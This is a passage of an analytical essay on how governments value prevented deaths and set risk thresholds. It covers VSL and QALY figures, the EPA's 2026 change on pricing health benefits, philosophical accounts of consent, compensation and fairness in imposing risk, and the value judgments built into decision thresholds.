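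The Green Book gives no current price for a prevented death and refers officials to the Department for Transport's *TAG data book*, a set of spreadsheets. The £70,000 is the value of one quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. A Treasury minister confirmed the figure in a written answer in March 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025).

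British values for preventing a death have been much lower than American ones. HSE's £1.65 million was worth about $3 million at 2008 exchange rates, while the US transport department's value for 2012 was $9.1 million. Americans earn more than Britons, but not three times more, so much of the gap probably comes from method. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while Britain has relied on surveys.

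### Rich and poor

People's willingness to pay for lower risk depends on what they can afford. Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found in *The Value of a Statistical Life* (2003), a review of more than 60 studies, that the VSL rises by about 5% to 6% when income rises by 10%. The US transport department raises its figure as real incomes grow, which is one reason the figure has risen by more than half since 2012. But in any given year it uses the same value for rich and poor Americans. The EPA also tells its analysts to use one value whatever the income of the people affected.

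Suppose a filter would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for everyone in two towns of equal size, at a cost of $80 per resident. Residents of the poorer town would each be willing to pay $40 for it, and residents of the richer town $160.

| | Poorer town | Richer town |
|---|---|---|
| VSL based on the town's own residents | $4 million | $16 million |
| Decision with separate values | Reject the filter | Install it |
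| Average VSL for both towns | $10 million | $10 million |
| Decision with the average | Install the filter | Install it |

With separate values, the regulator would protect only the richer town, although the filter would prevent as many deaths in the other one. With the average, it would give both towns the same protection. No study of wages or survey answers could show whether equal protection is right, so choosing between the average and separate values is a moral decision.

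Using the average can also harm the people it appears to favour. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Valuing Life: A Plea for Disaggregation* (2004) that people do not gain from a rule that makes them buy safety for more than they think it is worth. If the poorer town's residents pay for the filter through their water bills, each spends $80 on something they value at $40, and some might have preferred to spend the money on heating or a visit to the dentist. Sunstein recognised that his argument is much weaker if a factory pays for the filter. The residents then get the protection free, and their poverty is no reason to give them less of it.

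Climate economists faced this problem in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was preparing its second report. A draft chapter on the costs of climate change valued a death at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in the poorest, so ten deaths in Bangladesh would count as much as one in Germany. The Global Commons Institute, a London campaign group, led protests, and several governments objected. David Pearce, the economist who led work on the chapter, replied that the figures represented what people would pay for their own safety and did not rank the worth of human beings. Pearce and his colleagues refused to rewrite the chapter, but governments did not endorse its values in the summary for policymakers.

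Pearce's reply would be a fair defence if Bangladesh were deciding how much of its own budget to spend on flood barriers instead of clinics, but it is a poor one when the emissions come mostly from richer countries. In that case, the victims' low willingness to pay mainly reflects how little money they have, and using it makes the harm look cheap to the people causing it.

International estimates still vary with income. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) offers interim values for the World Health Organization, which has yet to update its methods. The paper projects that the global average will rise from roughly 3.8 million to 9.77 million international dollars by 2100. (An international dollar buys in any country what a US dollar buys in the United States.) Because the values depend on income, the paper recommends that analysts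 report separately who gains and who loses.

### Old and young

In 2003 EPA analysed the Clear Skies initiative, a plan to cut pollution from power stations, using a value 37% lower for older people. The reduction mattered because many of the people killed by air pollution are already old or ill. Critics called it a "senior discount", and EPA dropped it after the outcry. American agencies have avoided lower values for older people ever since, according to an article by Thomas Kniesner and Viscusi quoted in the Federal Register (2026).

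The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and furniture, tried the opposite adjustment. In 2024 it told its analysts to test their results with a value for children of about $26 million, twice the value for adults. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 because the evidence came from only four surveys, whose participants included parents in Milan and Orlando, and none of the surveys concerned injuries from products. It also objected that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday. The commission said it could still give priority to children for policy reasons, but should do so without "placing a thumb on the benefit-cost scale".

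A single value for all ages is simple, but it treats a few extra months for a 90-year-old as equal to 70 extra years for a child. Regulators can avoid this by counting years of life instead of lives. The table compares the two measures, valuing each death prevented at £2 million and each year of life in full health at the Treasury's figure of £70,000.

| | Cleaner air | Safer roads |
|---|---|---|
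| Deaths prevented | 100 | 20 |
| Years of life left to each person | 5 | 50 |
| Value if officials count lives | £200 million | £40 million |
| Value if officials count years | £35 million | £70 million |

Cleaner air is worth five times as much by one method and half as much by the other, although the medical evidence is the same in both rows. EPA faced this problem with ozone, a gas that damages the lungs. Some evidence suggested that cutting ozone adds very little to life expectancy, so EPA (2006) asked its science advisers how to value life extensions of different lengths.

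Sunstein defended counting the years of life a policy saves, rather than the number of lives, in *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay* (2004). Everyone who is old was once young, so a policy that favours the young can benefit each person over a whole lifetime. This argument works better for a permanent policy than for a new one, because people who are 80 when the government adopts it get less protection now and didn't have the benefit when they were young.

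Willingness to pay does not clearly support either method. In the Ontario survey, age made no difference until about 70, after which people would pay roughly 30% less. If value depended only on the years left, 60-year-olds would have been willing to pay much less than 40-year-olds.

A further objection is that adjusting years for health makes extending a disabled person's life count for less than extending someone else's, as when a year with a disability counts as 0.6 of a year in full health. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) asks who should define quality of life, since the ratings often come from surveys or models rather than from the patients themselves. The committee, which checks the British government's impact assessments, also notes that departments use different prices for a QALY. NICE, the body that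 recommends treatments for the National Health Service, generally used £20,000 to £30,000, less than half the Treasury's figure.

### Objections to pricing life

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling reject economists' common defence that they price risks, not lives. They argue that a risk of 1 in 100,000 spread over a million people will kill about ten of them, and that these deaths are no less real because nobody could name the victims in advance. They also doubt that the wages people accept for dangerous jobs show what others would demand to let a company pollute their air. *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (2004), which they wrote with Rachel Massey, argues that cost-benefit analysis would have opposed some of the best environmental decisions, such as removing lead from petrol, because officials could not yet put a price on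 most of the benefits.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). Suppose a father takes a job in a mine because he has to feed his children. An economist treats his wage as the price of his safety, but he may see the job as an obligation to his family, and would be angry if a regulator used his decision to justify weaker safety rules. Anderson also argues that people shopping or looking for work choose individually from limited options, while as citizens they can discuss what protection everyone should have and change those options.

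Sunstein and Viscusi reply that governments trade money against lives whether or not they state a price. A council that spends £300,000 on a library instead of a pedestrian crossing has implicitly put a limit on the value of the lives the crossing would save. In *Valuing Life* (2014), Sunstein, who had reviewed federal regulations in the Obama administration, defends stating such trade-offs openly. These implicit prices can also vary widely. Viscusi's 1993 review cites estimates that a 1972 American asbestos standard cost $7.4 million per life saved, while a stricter one in 1986 cost $89.3 million.

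Viscusi adds that putting a price on lives can lead to stronger protection. In *Pricing Lives* (2018), he describes a dispute in the early 1980s over a proposal to make employers label dangerous chemicals. The government's workplace safety agency had valued deaths by lost earnings, and the White House budget office rejected the rule because its costs exceeded its estimated benefits. When Viscusi used the VSL instead, the estimated benefits rose about tenfold and exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

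The defenders are right that a government cannot avoid the trade-off by refusing to name a price, but it could just as well choose the price after a public debate as infer it from miners' wages. The chemical labels example also weakens Viscusi's case as well as supporting it, because the decision was reversed when someone measured the value of the prevented deaths differently, even though the number of deaths had not changed. When EPA was considering new values in 2011, Kysar (2011) complained in *As the VSL Turns* that technical terms were hiding moral decisions of this kind.

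### EPA stops pricing the benefits of cleaner air

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and the fine particles often called soot. It announced the change in a rule on gas-burning turbines in power stations. The agency said it would keep estimating what its rules cost industry. It also said it would keep counting emissions, but would not put a dollar value on their effects until it was "confident enough in the modeling" to do so.

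EPA's stated reason was uncertainty. *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* (Hirji) reports that, according to the rule, earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" and the effects had become less certain as pollution fell. This is mainly a scientific doubt about how much harm small amounts of pollution do. The agency did not claim to have found a better dollar value for preventing a death.

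Critics accused EPA of valuing lives at zero. The agency's spokeswoman, Brigit Hirsch, replied that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering", according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution rules* (2026). In principle she is right, because an official can weigh a count of illnesses and deaths against a cost in dollars without converting one into the other. Ackerman and Heinzerling would prefer something like that.

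But EPA stopped putting a dollar value on benefits while still putting one on costs. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, says in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits are easier to ignore when they have no dollar figure and costs still do. The Green Book likewise warns that leaving the value of preventing deaths out of British appraisals would in effect treat safety as worthless. Viscusi called the use of a zero value "unprecedented" and said the air rules in question account for most of the mortality benefits of recent EPA regulations.

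Uncertainty is also a weak reason not to publish a figure. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji that the agency could give a range, as it had done before. For its 2024 standard on fine particles, EPA had estimated up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the benefits would still be more than seven times the costs. By publishing a range from $7 to $77, the agency could have shown the public how unsure it was and that the standard was worth its cost.

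The practical effect depends on the law behind each rule. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, argues that critics have overstated the change, because Congress told EPA to regulate air pollution without weighing industry's costs against a dollar value for health. Presidents, not Congress, introduced the general requirement to compare costs and benefits. The commentary still predicts that the decision will influence the agency's priorities.

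A court ruling in June 2026 supports part of this argument. EPA had asked the federal appeals court in Washington to cancel the 2024 standard, which cut the permitted yearly average of fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The court refused (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The judges held that the law bases such standards on public health and leaves no room for cost, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid to Abandon Biden Soot Pollution Rule*. In July, a court ruled that EPA had violated the law over the same standard, and the agency has until early 2027 to put it into effect and identify the areas that exceed it (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*). Neither ruling concerned EPA's decision to stop pricing health benefits, and no court appears to have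 ruled on it by early October 2026.

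## Consent and fairness in exposing people to risk

An ordinary cost-benefit test treats two projects alike if they have the same costs, benefits and expected number of deaths. It ignores who would die, whether they agreed to the risk and whether they gain anything from the project. Moral philosophers disagree about how much these things matter, and their theories would produce different thresholds.

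Suppose a city can build a new water supply in three ways, all equally cheap and useful. One plan would flood a cave and drown a trapped explorer whose name everyone knows. Another would add a chemical to the water that gives each of a million residents an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. The third would require a dam with a 1% chance of bursting and killing all 100 people in the village below.

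| Plan | People exposed | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 1 | Certain death | 1 | 100% |
| Chemical | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| Dam | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1% |

The 63% figure treats the residents' risks as independent: 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63. If all these risks fell within one year, HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public would rule out the cave and the dam, but the chemical would be at the broadly acceptable level. Applying a limit on individual risk therefore already gives different results from counting expected deaths.

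### Adding up expected harm

A utilitarian who counts every death equally and adds up expected harm would be indifferent between the three plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives two examples of what this approach requires. Nobody may prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, because the first carries 0.001 expected deaths and the second 0.0005. And an official must expose one person to a 90% chance of death rather than expose a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because the expected deaths are 0.9 rather than 1.

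American regulators work under a similar rule. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) reports that President Reagan ordered federal agencies in 1981 to choose objectives that "maximize the net benefits to society", and that Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed the approach. Applied strictly, the rule leaves no room for a separate cap to protect the person at greatest risk. The threshold would be the point where further safety costs more than it is worth.

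The economist John Harsanyi argued for this approach by imagining people who choose the rules of a society before they know who they will be, with an equal chance of ending up as anyone in it. If the explorer and the villagers are among the city's million people, each plan gives a chooser the same one-in-a-million chance of death. With the dam, for example, a chooser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a villager, and the villagers have a 1 in 100 chance of dying. John Rawls, who assumed that the choosers know nothing about these probabilities, thought they would instead make the worst position in society as good as possible.

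The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people in existing societies face risks under conditions quite unlike this imagined ignorance. The villagers know they live below the dam. Harsanyi's argument shows why they might have agreed to the dam if they had not known this, but they can reasonably ask why that hypothetical agreement should bind them now.

### A right not to be put at risk

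Another approach is to say that everyone has a right not to be killed, and therefore a right that others not put them at risk of death. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a probability of harm would still violate a person's rights. If any probability does, however small, nobody would be allowed to drive through a town.

Rights-based theories could exempt very small probabilities of harm, as regulators do with their broadly acceptable level, but Nozick argued that this exemption fits badly with the rest of the theory. People who believe in such rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so they set no minimum for certain harms and would need a reason to set one for possible harms. Duty-based theories have the same problem, since a duty never to increase anyone's risk would forbid driving.

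Later philosophers have tried to distinguish permissible risks from impermissible ones. David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the observation that only some risks require the consent of the person exposed, and that someone who imposes a risk may owe compensation if it leads to harm. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks to the nature of risk, considering how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable. On a view like this, a careful driver kills someone only if something goes wrong, whereas the chemical kills people even when the water supply is working normally. A regulator might then set a stricter limit for the chemical than for driving, even if both were equally likely to kill.

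Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but allows society to override it. A person may put a neighbour at risk by driving because the neighbour may do the same, and both are better off than they would be without cars. People also exchange different kinds of risk, as when one benefits from a factory and another from an airport. Hansson therefore permits a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. In the version that Morgan-Knapp quotes, the person must also use the system's advantages and have as much influence over the risk as similarly exposed people can have without losing the system's benefits.

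This would make a threshold conditional. The city could not justify the dam by its 1% risk alone. It would also have to show that the villagers had a say in the decision and that they benefit from the wider system, perhaps by getting water from it too. The same risk could be impermissible in a village that gets nothing from the system.

Whether a risk passes Hansson's rule depends on how widely the regulator defines the system that must benefit everyone it endangers. If each chemical counted as its own system, most industry would have to stop. If the system were the whole society, the regulator would have to add up all its risks and benefits, which is impossible. Hansson settles on sectors such as transport or health care. Morgan-Knapp objects that this still doesn't work for the Amish, a religious community that mostly avoids cars. Modern transport endangers them and probably benefits them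 little, so Hansson's rule seems to forbid it.

### Prospects and outcomes

Under contractualism, a theory developed by philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. It is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. Contractualists usually compare the strongest individual complaints rather than adding up small ones. In Scanlon's best-known example, a man is suffering severe electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon would rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses much.

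When an action only creates a risk, contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects beforehand or the outcomes afterwards. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example by Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of recovering completely and a 0.1% chance of dying. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's prospects are:

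paralysing vaccine: 8

risky vaccine: (0.999 × 10) + (0.001 × 0) = 9.99

Any parent thinking only of their own child would choose the risky vaccine. Frick concludes that the government can justify this choice to each child, even though about 1,000 of them will die. Someone who judges the choice by its outcome would pick the paralysing vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally held this view but later changed his position and gave Frick credit.

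Frick's approach has an awkward consequence when the victims' fates are already settled. He rejects a vaccine that would certainly fail for 1,000 named children. Rüger supposes that doctors have tested all the children and found 1,000 for whom a vaccine cannot work, but a computer failure has erased their names. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 0.1% chance of dying, so Frick would have to permit the vaccine. If a technician recovered the names, using the vaccine would become impermissible, even though the same children would die.

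Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to avoid this by counting the complaint of anyone whose fate is already fixed, whether or not people know who it is. He uses an example by Michael Otsuka in which a government can stop a deadly comet in two ways. In one, a Florida man loses his leg. The other releases dust over 40 million Californians and kills the only one with a particular genetic predisposition. Steuwer would spare the Californian, whom the dust would be certain to kill. But if a truly random wheel picked the victim, he would save the man's leg, since each Californian would face at most a 1 in 40 million risk beforehand. Rüger doubts that such randomness exists in nature and thinks a moral theory should not depend on it.

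For the water supply, the two approaches rank the chemical and the dam in opposite orders. The table gives the strongest individual complaint under each approach. Its entries for outcomes follow Steuwer's suggestion that contractualists should discount the complaint of the person who ends up worst off by the chance that nobody is harmed.

| Plan | Judged by prospects | Judged by outcomes |
|---|---|---|
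| Cave | Certain death | Certain death |
| Chemical | 1 in a million chance of death | 63% chance of death |
| Dam | 1 in 100 chance of death | 1 in 100 chance of death |

Judging a risk by each person's prospects supports a cap on individual risk, which the dam would exceed. If outcomes are what matter, the case is instead for limiting the chance that anyone dies. This limit becomes stricter as more people are exposed. Keeping that chance to 1% in a city of a million would mean limiting each resident's risk to about 1 in 100 million. Few large industries could meet this standard, so a cap on individual risk is more workable, provided that the regulator calculates the risk for the right person.

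Both approaches treat the cave as the worst plan. Lazar's *Risky Killing* (2017) gives a further reason, arguing that killing an innocent person is worse when the risk to that person was higher, because it shows greater disrespect and does more to undermine the victim's security. By this argument, the city would treat an anonymous explorer just as badly as a named one by flooding the cave, although the public would probably be less upset, as Schelling predicted.

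### A miner's wages and a neighbour's address

Consent could remove many of these complaints, but it is often hard to tell whether someone has given it. Economists defend the higher risks that regulators permit at work by arguing that workers willingly accept them for extra pay. *Risky business* (2002), an article about nuclear workers, questions this defence.

Compensating people for a risk is different from getting their consent. If a city sent a cheque to every villager living below its dam, it would compensate them without asking them. An amateur climber consents to risk without being paid. A miner's wage may compensate him for the danger, but he has consented only if he knew about the danger and had a reasonable alternative. His consent also covers only the risk he knew about. If he accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and the owner then neglects the roof supports until the risk doubles,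 he has not consented to the increase.

The hardest case is a miner who understands the risk but would otherwise be unemployed. Banning the job would take away what he considers his best option, so his choice is a good reason to let him work there. But it does little to justify the owner leaving out a cheap roof support, because nobody offered the miner the same job with the support in place. This favours combining a higher risk limit for workers than for the public with a duty to reduce the risk below that limit, as British law does.

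People who live near a nuclear plant or a hazardous waste site have not necessarily consented to the risk. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette reports that only 10% to 12% of Americans would choose a home less than a mile from either. Some residents may belong to that minority, but others may have moved in before the plant or site was there, or may be unable to afford to leave.

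Suppose a new plant lowers the price of nearby houses by £20,000. Someone who knows the danger and then buys a house receives a discount for accepting it. The previous owner funded that discount by selling for less, and a neighbour who stays has lost £20,000 and bears the risk as well. The buyer, the neighbour and a child born next door all face the same danger, but only the buyer has plausibly agreed to it.

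Shrader-Frechette proposes that people should give free and informed consent to the risks that others impose on them. If this required everyone to agree, a single resident could block any project, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that citizens with such vetoes would create "a society of stalemates". A local vote would avoid the deadlock, but the people who lost it would not have consented. HSE acknowledges that individuals do not bear major industrial risks "of their own free will". The public discussion it recommends usefully gives them a say in the decision, but a regulator should still limit the risk to anyone who has not agreed to it.

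### Compensation

If a regulator cannot obtain everyone's consent to a risky activity, it can at least try to ensure that each person's expected benefits are at least as large as their expected harms. Morgan-Knapp would permit the activity only if it meets this condition. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, in which large gains for some people can outweigh losses for others.

Suppose a gas well exposes a neighbour to an expected harm of £300 a year and saves her £100 a year on heating. The company could strengthen the well casing until the expected harm fell to £100, or it could pay her at least £200 a year. Morgan-Knapp accepts either solution. He would also allow payments to victims after an accident, but notes that the company may be bankrupt by then. Regulators could therefore make companies pay into a fund in advance, in proportion to the risk they create. Compensation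 also solves the problem in the case of the Amish, since a tax on air travel could pay for something they value, such as support for their schools.

Shrader-Frechette likewise wants exposed people to have a right to compensation. She also supports market-share liability, under which each producer of a harmful product pays according to its share of sales. This helps a victim who cannot prove which company's product caused an illness.

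Compensation can make an unfair distribution of risk worse. An extra £200 is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one, so a company would spend least on compensation by putting its wells near the poor. Morgan-Knapp replies that the people living there would not expect to be worse off, and might gain. That is a reasonable defence of one well, but it is less convincing if a poor town ends up with every dangerous plant in the region. A regulator could prevent this by capping each person's total risk from all sources.

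Payments to victims also raise a difficulty for contractualists who judge a risk only by people's prospects beforehand. If the risk was worth accepting for everyone at that point, a person who later develops cancer seems to have no complaint. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this approach cannot explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. The promise of payment may have made the risk worth accepting, as with Morgan-Knapp's fund. But if the risk was worth accepting without that promise, the case for paying the victim has to rest on how things turned out.

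### Susceptible people and future people

A limit on individual risk can fail to protect people who are more susceptible than average. Suppose the chemical in the city's water harms only the one in 1,000 residents who have an enzyme deficiency. The average risk is still one in a million, but each of the 1,000 people with the deficiency has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, ten times HSE's yearly maximum for the public. An official who looks at the average resident would approve the chemical, even though the risk to the susceptible group would be grounds for rejecting it.

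These residents have the deficiency before the city decides anything, so Steuwer's reasoning supports using the higher figure even if nobody has been tested. Frick's less demanding approach would let a government go ahead without identifying the victims if the test were very expensive, because there are justifiable limits on what it must spend to learn about each person. Some limit on testing is reasonable, but once officials know that a susceptible group exists, they can set the threshold for that group without knowing who its members are.

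Future people cannot consent to a risk or vote on it. HSE notes that regulation can shift risk from people alive now to a later generation. Someone who lives above a nuclear waste store in 500 years will not have used the electricity from the plants that produced the waste. That person also cannot impose a risk on us in exchange, so Hansson's system of mutual advantage works for them only if inherited benefits such as roads and medicine count. Compensation is also unreliable, because the fund that pays it would have to outlast the company and perhaps the state.

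Cost-benefit analysis may give future people even less protection. If analysts discount later benefits by 3% a year, preventing a death 100 years from now is worth about a nineteenth as much as preventing one today. A fixed limit on yearly individual risk avoids this by giving people alive in 100 years the same protection as people alive now.

### Blame

The moral character of a risk can also depend on its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing one down without checking whether anyone is below. Both acts are wrong, but they differ in more than the probability of harm.

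In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, Jonathan Wolff argues that risk analysis, which usually considers only the hazard and its probability, should also consider the cause. A house fire may start because a rodent chewed a wire, an electrician was careless or somebody committed arson. The deaths are equally terrible in each case, but people may want the government to prevent arson first. They would also blame a railway more for a derailment caused by bad track maintenance than for one caused by a car that burst a tyre and crashed through the fence.

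A regulator could express this by weighting deaths for which someone is to blame. HSE set a precedent for weights when it doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer, because it believed people would pay more to avoid one. Wolff aims to describe what influences people's attitudes. He does not say whether blame should have a similar effect, and he leaves open whether regulators should simply save as many lives as they can afford.

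Giving a death more weight when someone is to blame for it would sometimes mean saving fewer lives. Suppose the same money could prevent either one death from arson or two from faulty wiring. If the state counted an arson death as more than twice as bad as a wiring death, it would choose the arson programme. The family of someone killed by faulty wiring could fairly object that the victim deserved as much protection as anyone else. Blame is a better guide to whom the state should punish and who should pay for safety than to how much protection each person should get.

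### The cost of caution

Strict safety limits can also cause deaths. After four people died in a derailment at Hatfield in England, the rail industry imposed speed restrictions across the network while engineers checked the track. Trains became so unreliable that many passengers drove instead, which is far more dangerous. Wolff cites an estimate of as many as five extra road deaths in the first month. He notes that the estimate appeared without a source, so the number is doubtful, but moving passengers from trains to cars certainly increased their risk.

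Wolff also describes a proposed system to stop trains passing red lights. Even its defenders admitted that it would cost nearly £100 million for each passenger it saved. If road improvements could prevent a death for £2 million, the same money would save about 50 people. Safety can also threaten livelihoods. Closing coal mines is the surest way to prevent deaths in them, but it would put the miners out of work.

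Protecting the people at greatest risk can also mean saving fewer lives, a conflict John (2014) examines in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. Suppose 100 people each have a 1 in 100 chance of dying from a disease, and a million others each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. On average, one person in the small group and ten in the large group would die. If a health service can afford to halve the risk in only one group, it would prevent an average of half a death by helping the small group and five deaths by helping the large one.

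These examples are a strong argument against giving the worst-off person absolute priority, or tightening a limit without asking what people will do instead. They are a weaker argument against capping the risk that a company may impose on its neighbours. Wolff points out that a railway that saves money on signals will not normally spend it on safer roads, because a firm controls only its own operations. The lives saved by a cheap water supply would also not make it permissible to drown the explorer.

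Caution also puts particular people at risk. After the Hatfield derailment, lower speed limits on the railway made passengers safer from another derailment but put more cars on the road. Pedestrians and other motorists had not agreed to that added risk either.

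## Whether facts alone can fix a threshold

Like the Hatfield speed restrictions, any safety threshold can go wrong in two ways: people may take a precaution they did not need, or go without one they did. The argument that choosing a threshold is a moral decision starts from there. It has four premises:

1. A risk estimate alone does not settle what anyone should do.
2. A threshold does settle it, because the decision changes at that number.
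3. To get from an estimate to a threshold, somebody has to weigh the harm of a needless precaution against the harm of missing a real danger.
4. The weights are not findings.

If all four are true, facts alone cannot fix a threshold.

### Testing the premises

Even an alarming estimate leads to a decision only when combined with a judgment about what matters. If an engineer reports that a bridge will probably collapse tonight, the council closes it without debating values, because everyone involved cares far more about the people on the bridge than about delays to traffic. An army hoping that enemy tanks would cross the bridge would leave it open on the same estimate.

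The word "threshold" can mean a limit that by definition settles a decision, or a point at which a physical effect begins. Steel of a given grade begins to bend permanently at a certain stress, and a poison may have no effect below a certain dose. These are facts of nature that nobody chooses. An engineer who sets the maximum load of a crane still has to decide how far below the bending point to stay.

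People can also pick a threshold without weighing anything, for example by copying another country's. The philosopher Gregor Betz points out in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) that if a scientist settled an open question by rolling a die, it would be unclear which moral view she had adopted. The third premise is therefore about justifying a threshold, since someone who had to defend the number would need a better reason than a die roll.

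The last premise is the most controversial, because economists do measure how people weigh money against danger. They learn what people want this way, but whether a regulator should use their results is a separate question, as the example of the two towns with different incomes showed. The premise also doesn't imply that moral views are mere opinions. There could be one correct way to weigh a death against a day's lost work, but measuring radiation or river levels wouldn't reveal it.

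### The simplest decision threshold

Suppose the manager of a riverside campsite has to decide whether to evacuate it. If she evacuates and no flood comes, she causes a needless harm, A. If she does nothing and the river floods, the harm is B. The probability of a flood is p.

expected harm of evacuating = (1 − p) × A

expected harm of staying = p × B

She should evacuate when staying has the higher expected harm, so when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A. Rearranging gives the threshold:

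p > A / (A + B)

The harm of each error is the difference between the wrong choice and the right one. Suppose an evacuation costs £10,000 whether or not the river floods, and a flood would do £1 million of harm to people who stayed. The harm of evacuating unnecessarily (A) is then £10,000, and the harm of staying through a flood (B) is £990,000. B is 99 times A, so the threshold is 1%. If a flood would do only £100,000 of harm, B is £90,000, or nine times A, and the threshold is 10%. With a 5% chance of flooding, the manager should evacuate in the first case but not in the second.

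Two managers who agree on every fact about a campsite can still disagree about whether to evacuate it. If one thinks a missed flood is 99 times as bad as a needless evacuation and the other thinks it is 9 times as bad, only the first will evacuate when the chance of a flood is 5%.

The formula also works backwards. Anyone who acts at a given threshold, and wants to minimise expected harm, is treating the two errors as if they had a particular ratio:

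B / A = (1 − threshold) / threshold

| Threshold for intervening | Harm of a missed danger compared with a needless intervention |
|---|---|
| 50% | Equal |
| 20% | 4 times as great |
| 10% | 9 times as great |
| 1% | 99 times as great |
| 0.1% | 999 times as great |

Doctors have used this reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost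 certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

Some medical thresholds that appear to come from data alone also depend on a value judgment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) calculates one threshold for testing a patient and another for treating without a test, using the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Trials can show how many patients a drug saves and how many it makes ill, but the calculation also needs a figure that trials cannot provide, such as how many cases of severe nausea are as bad as one death.

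The formula assumes that people should minimise expected harm. Someone who only wanted to avoid the worst possible outcome would evacuate the campsite however unlikely the flood was. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called this rule "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general rule for decisions. He thought it suited some decisions, but admitted that nobody had explained which ones.

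### Rudner, Jeffrey and the polio vaccine

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientific work involves moral judgements, which would include the work of the forecaster who gave the campsite manager her 5%. The usual arguments for this view were that scientists choose their topics and have prejudices. Rudner was not satisfied with these, because an opponent can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science begins and that a good scientist tries to keep prejudice out of it.

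Rudner started instead from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel.

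Statistical tests make the choice visible. When no effect exists, a researcher who tests at the 5% significance level will still report one about one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question that way.

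Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a batch contains live virus. A doctor thinks using a bad batch would be 999 times as harmful as throwing away a good one, so she rejects any batch with a risk above 0.1%. A vet thinks it would be only nine times as harmful and accepts risks up to 10%. If a scientist tells both of them the risk is 1%, the doctor rejects the batch and the vet uses it, and each decision is right given how that person weighs the two errors. If the scientist instead declares the batch safe or unsafe, one of them gets bad advice.

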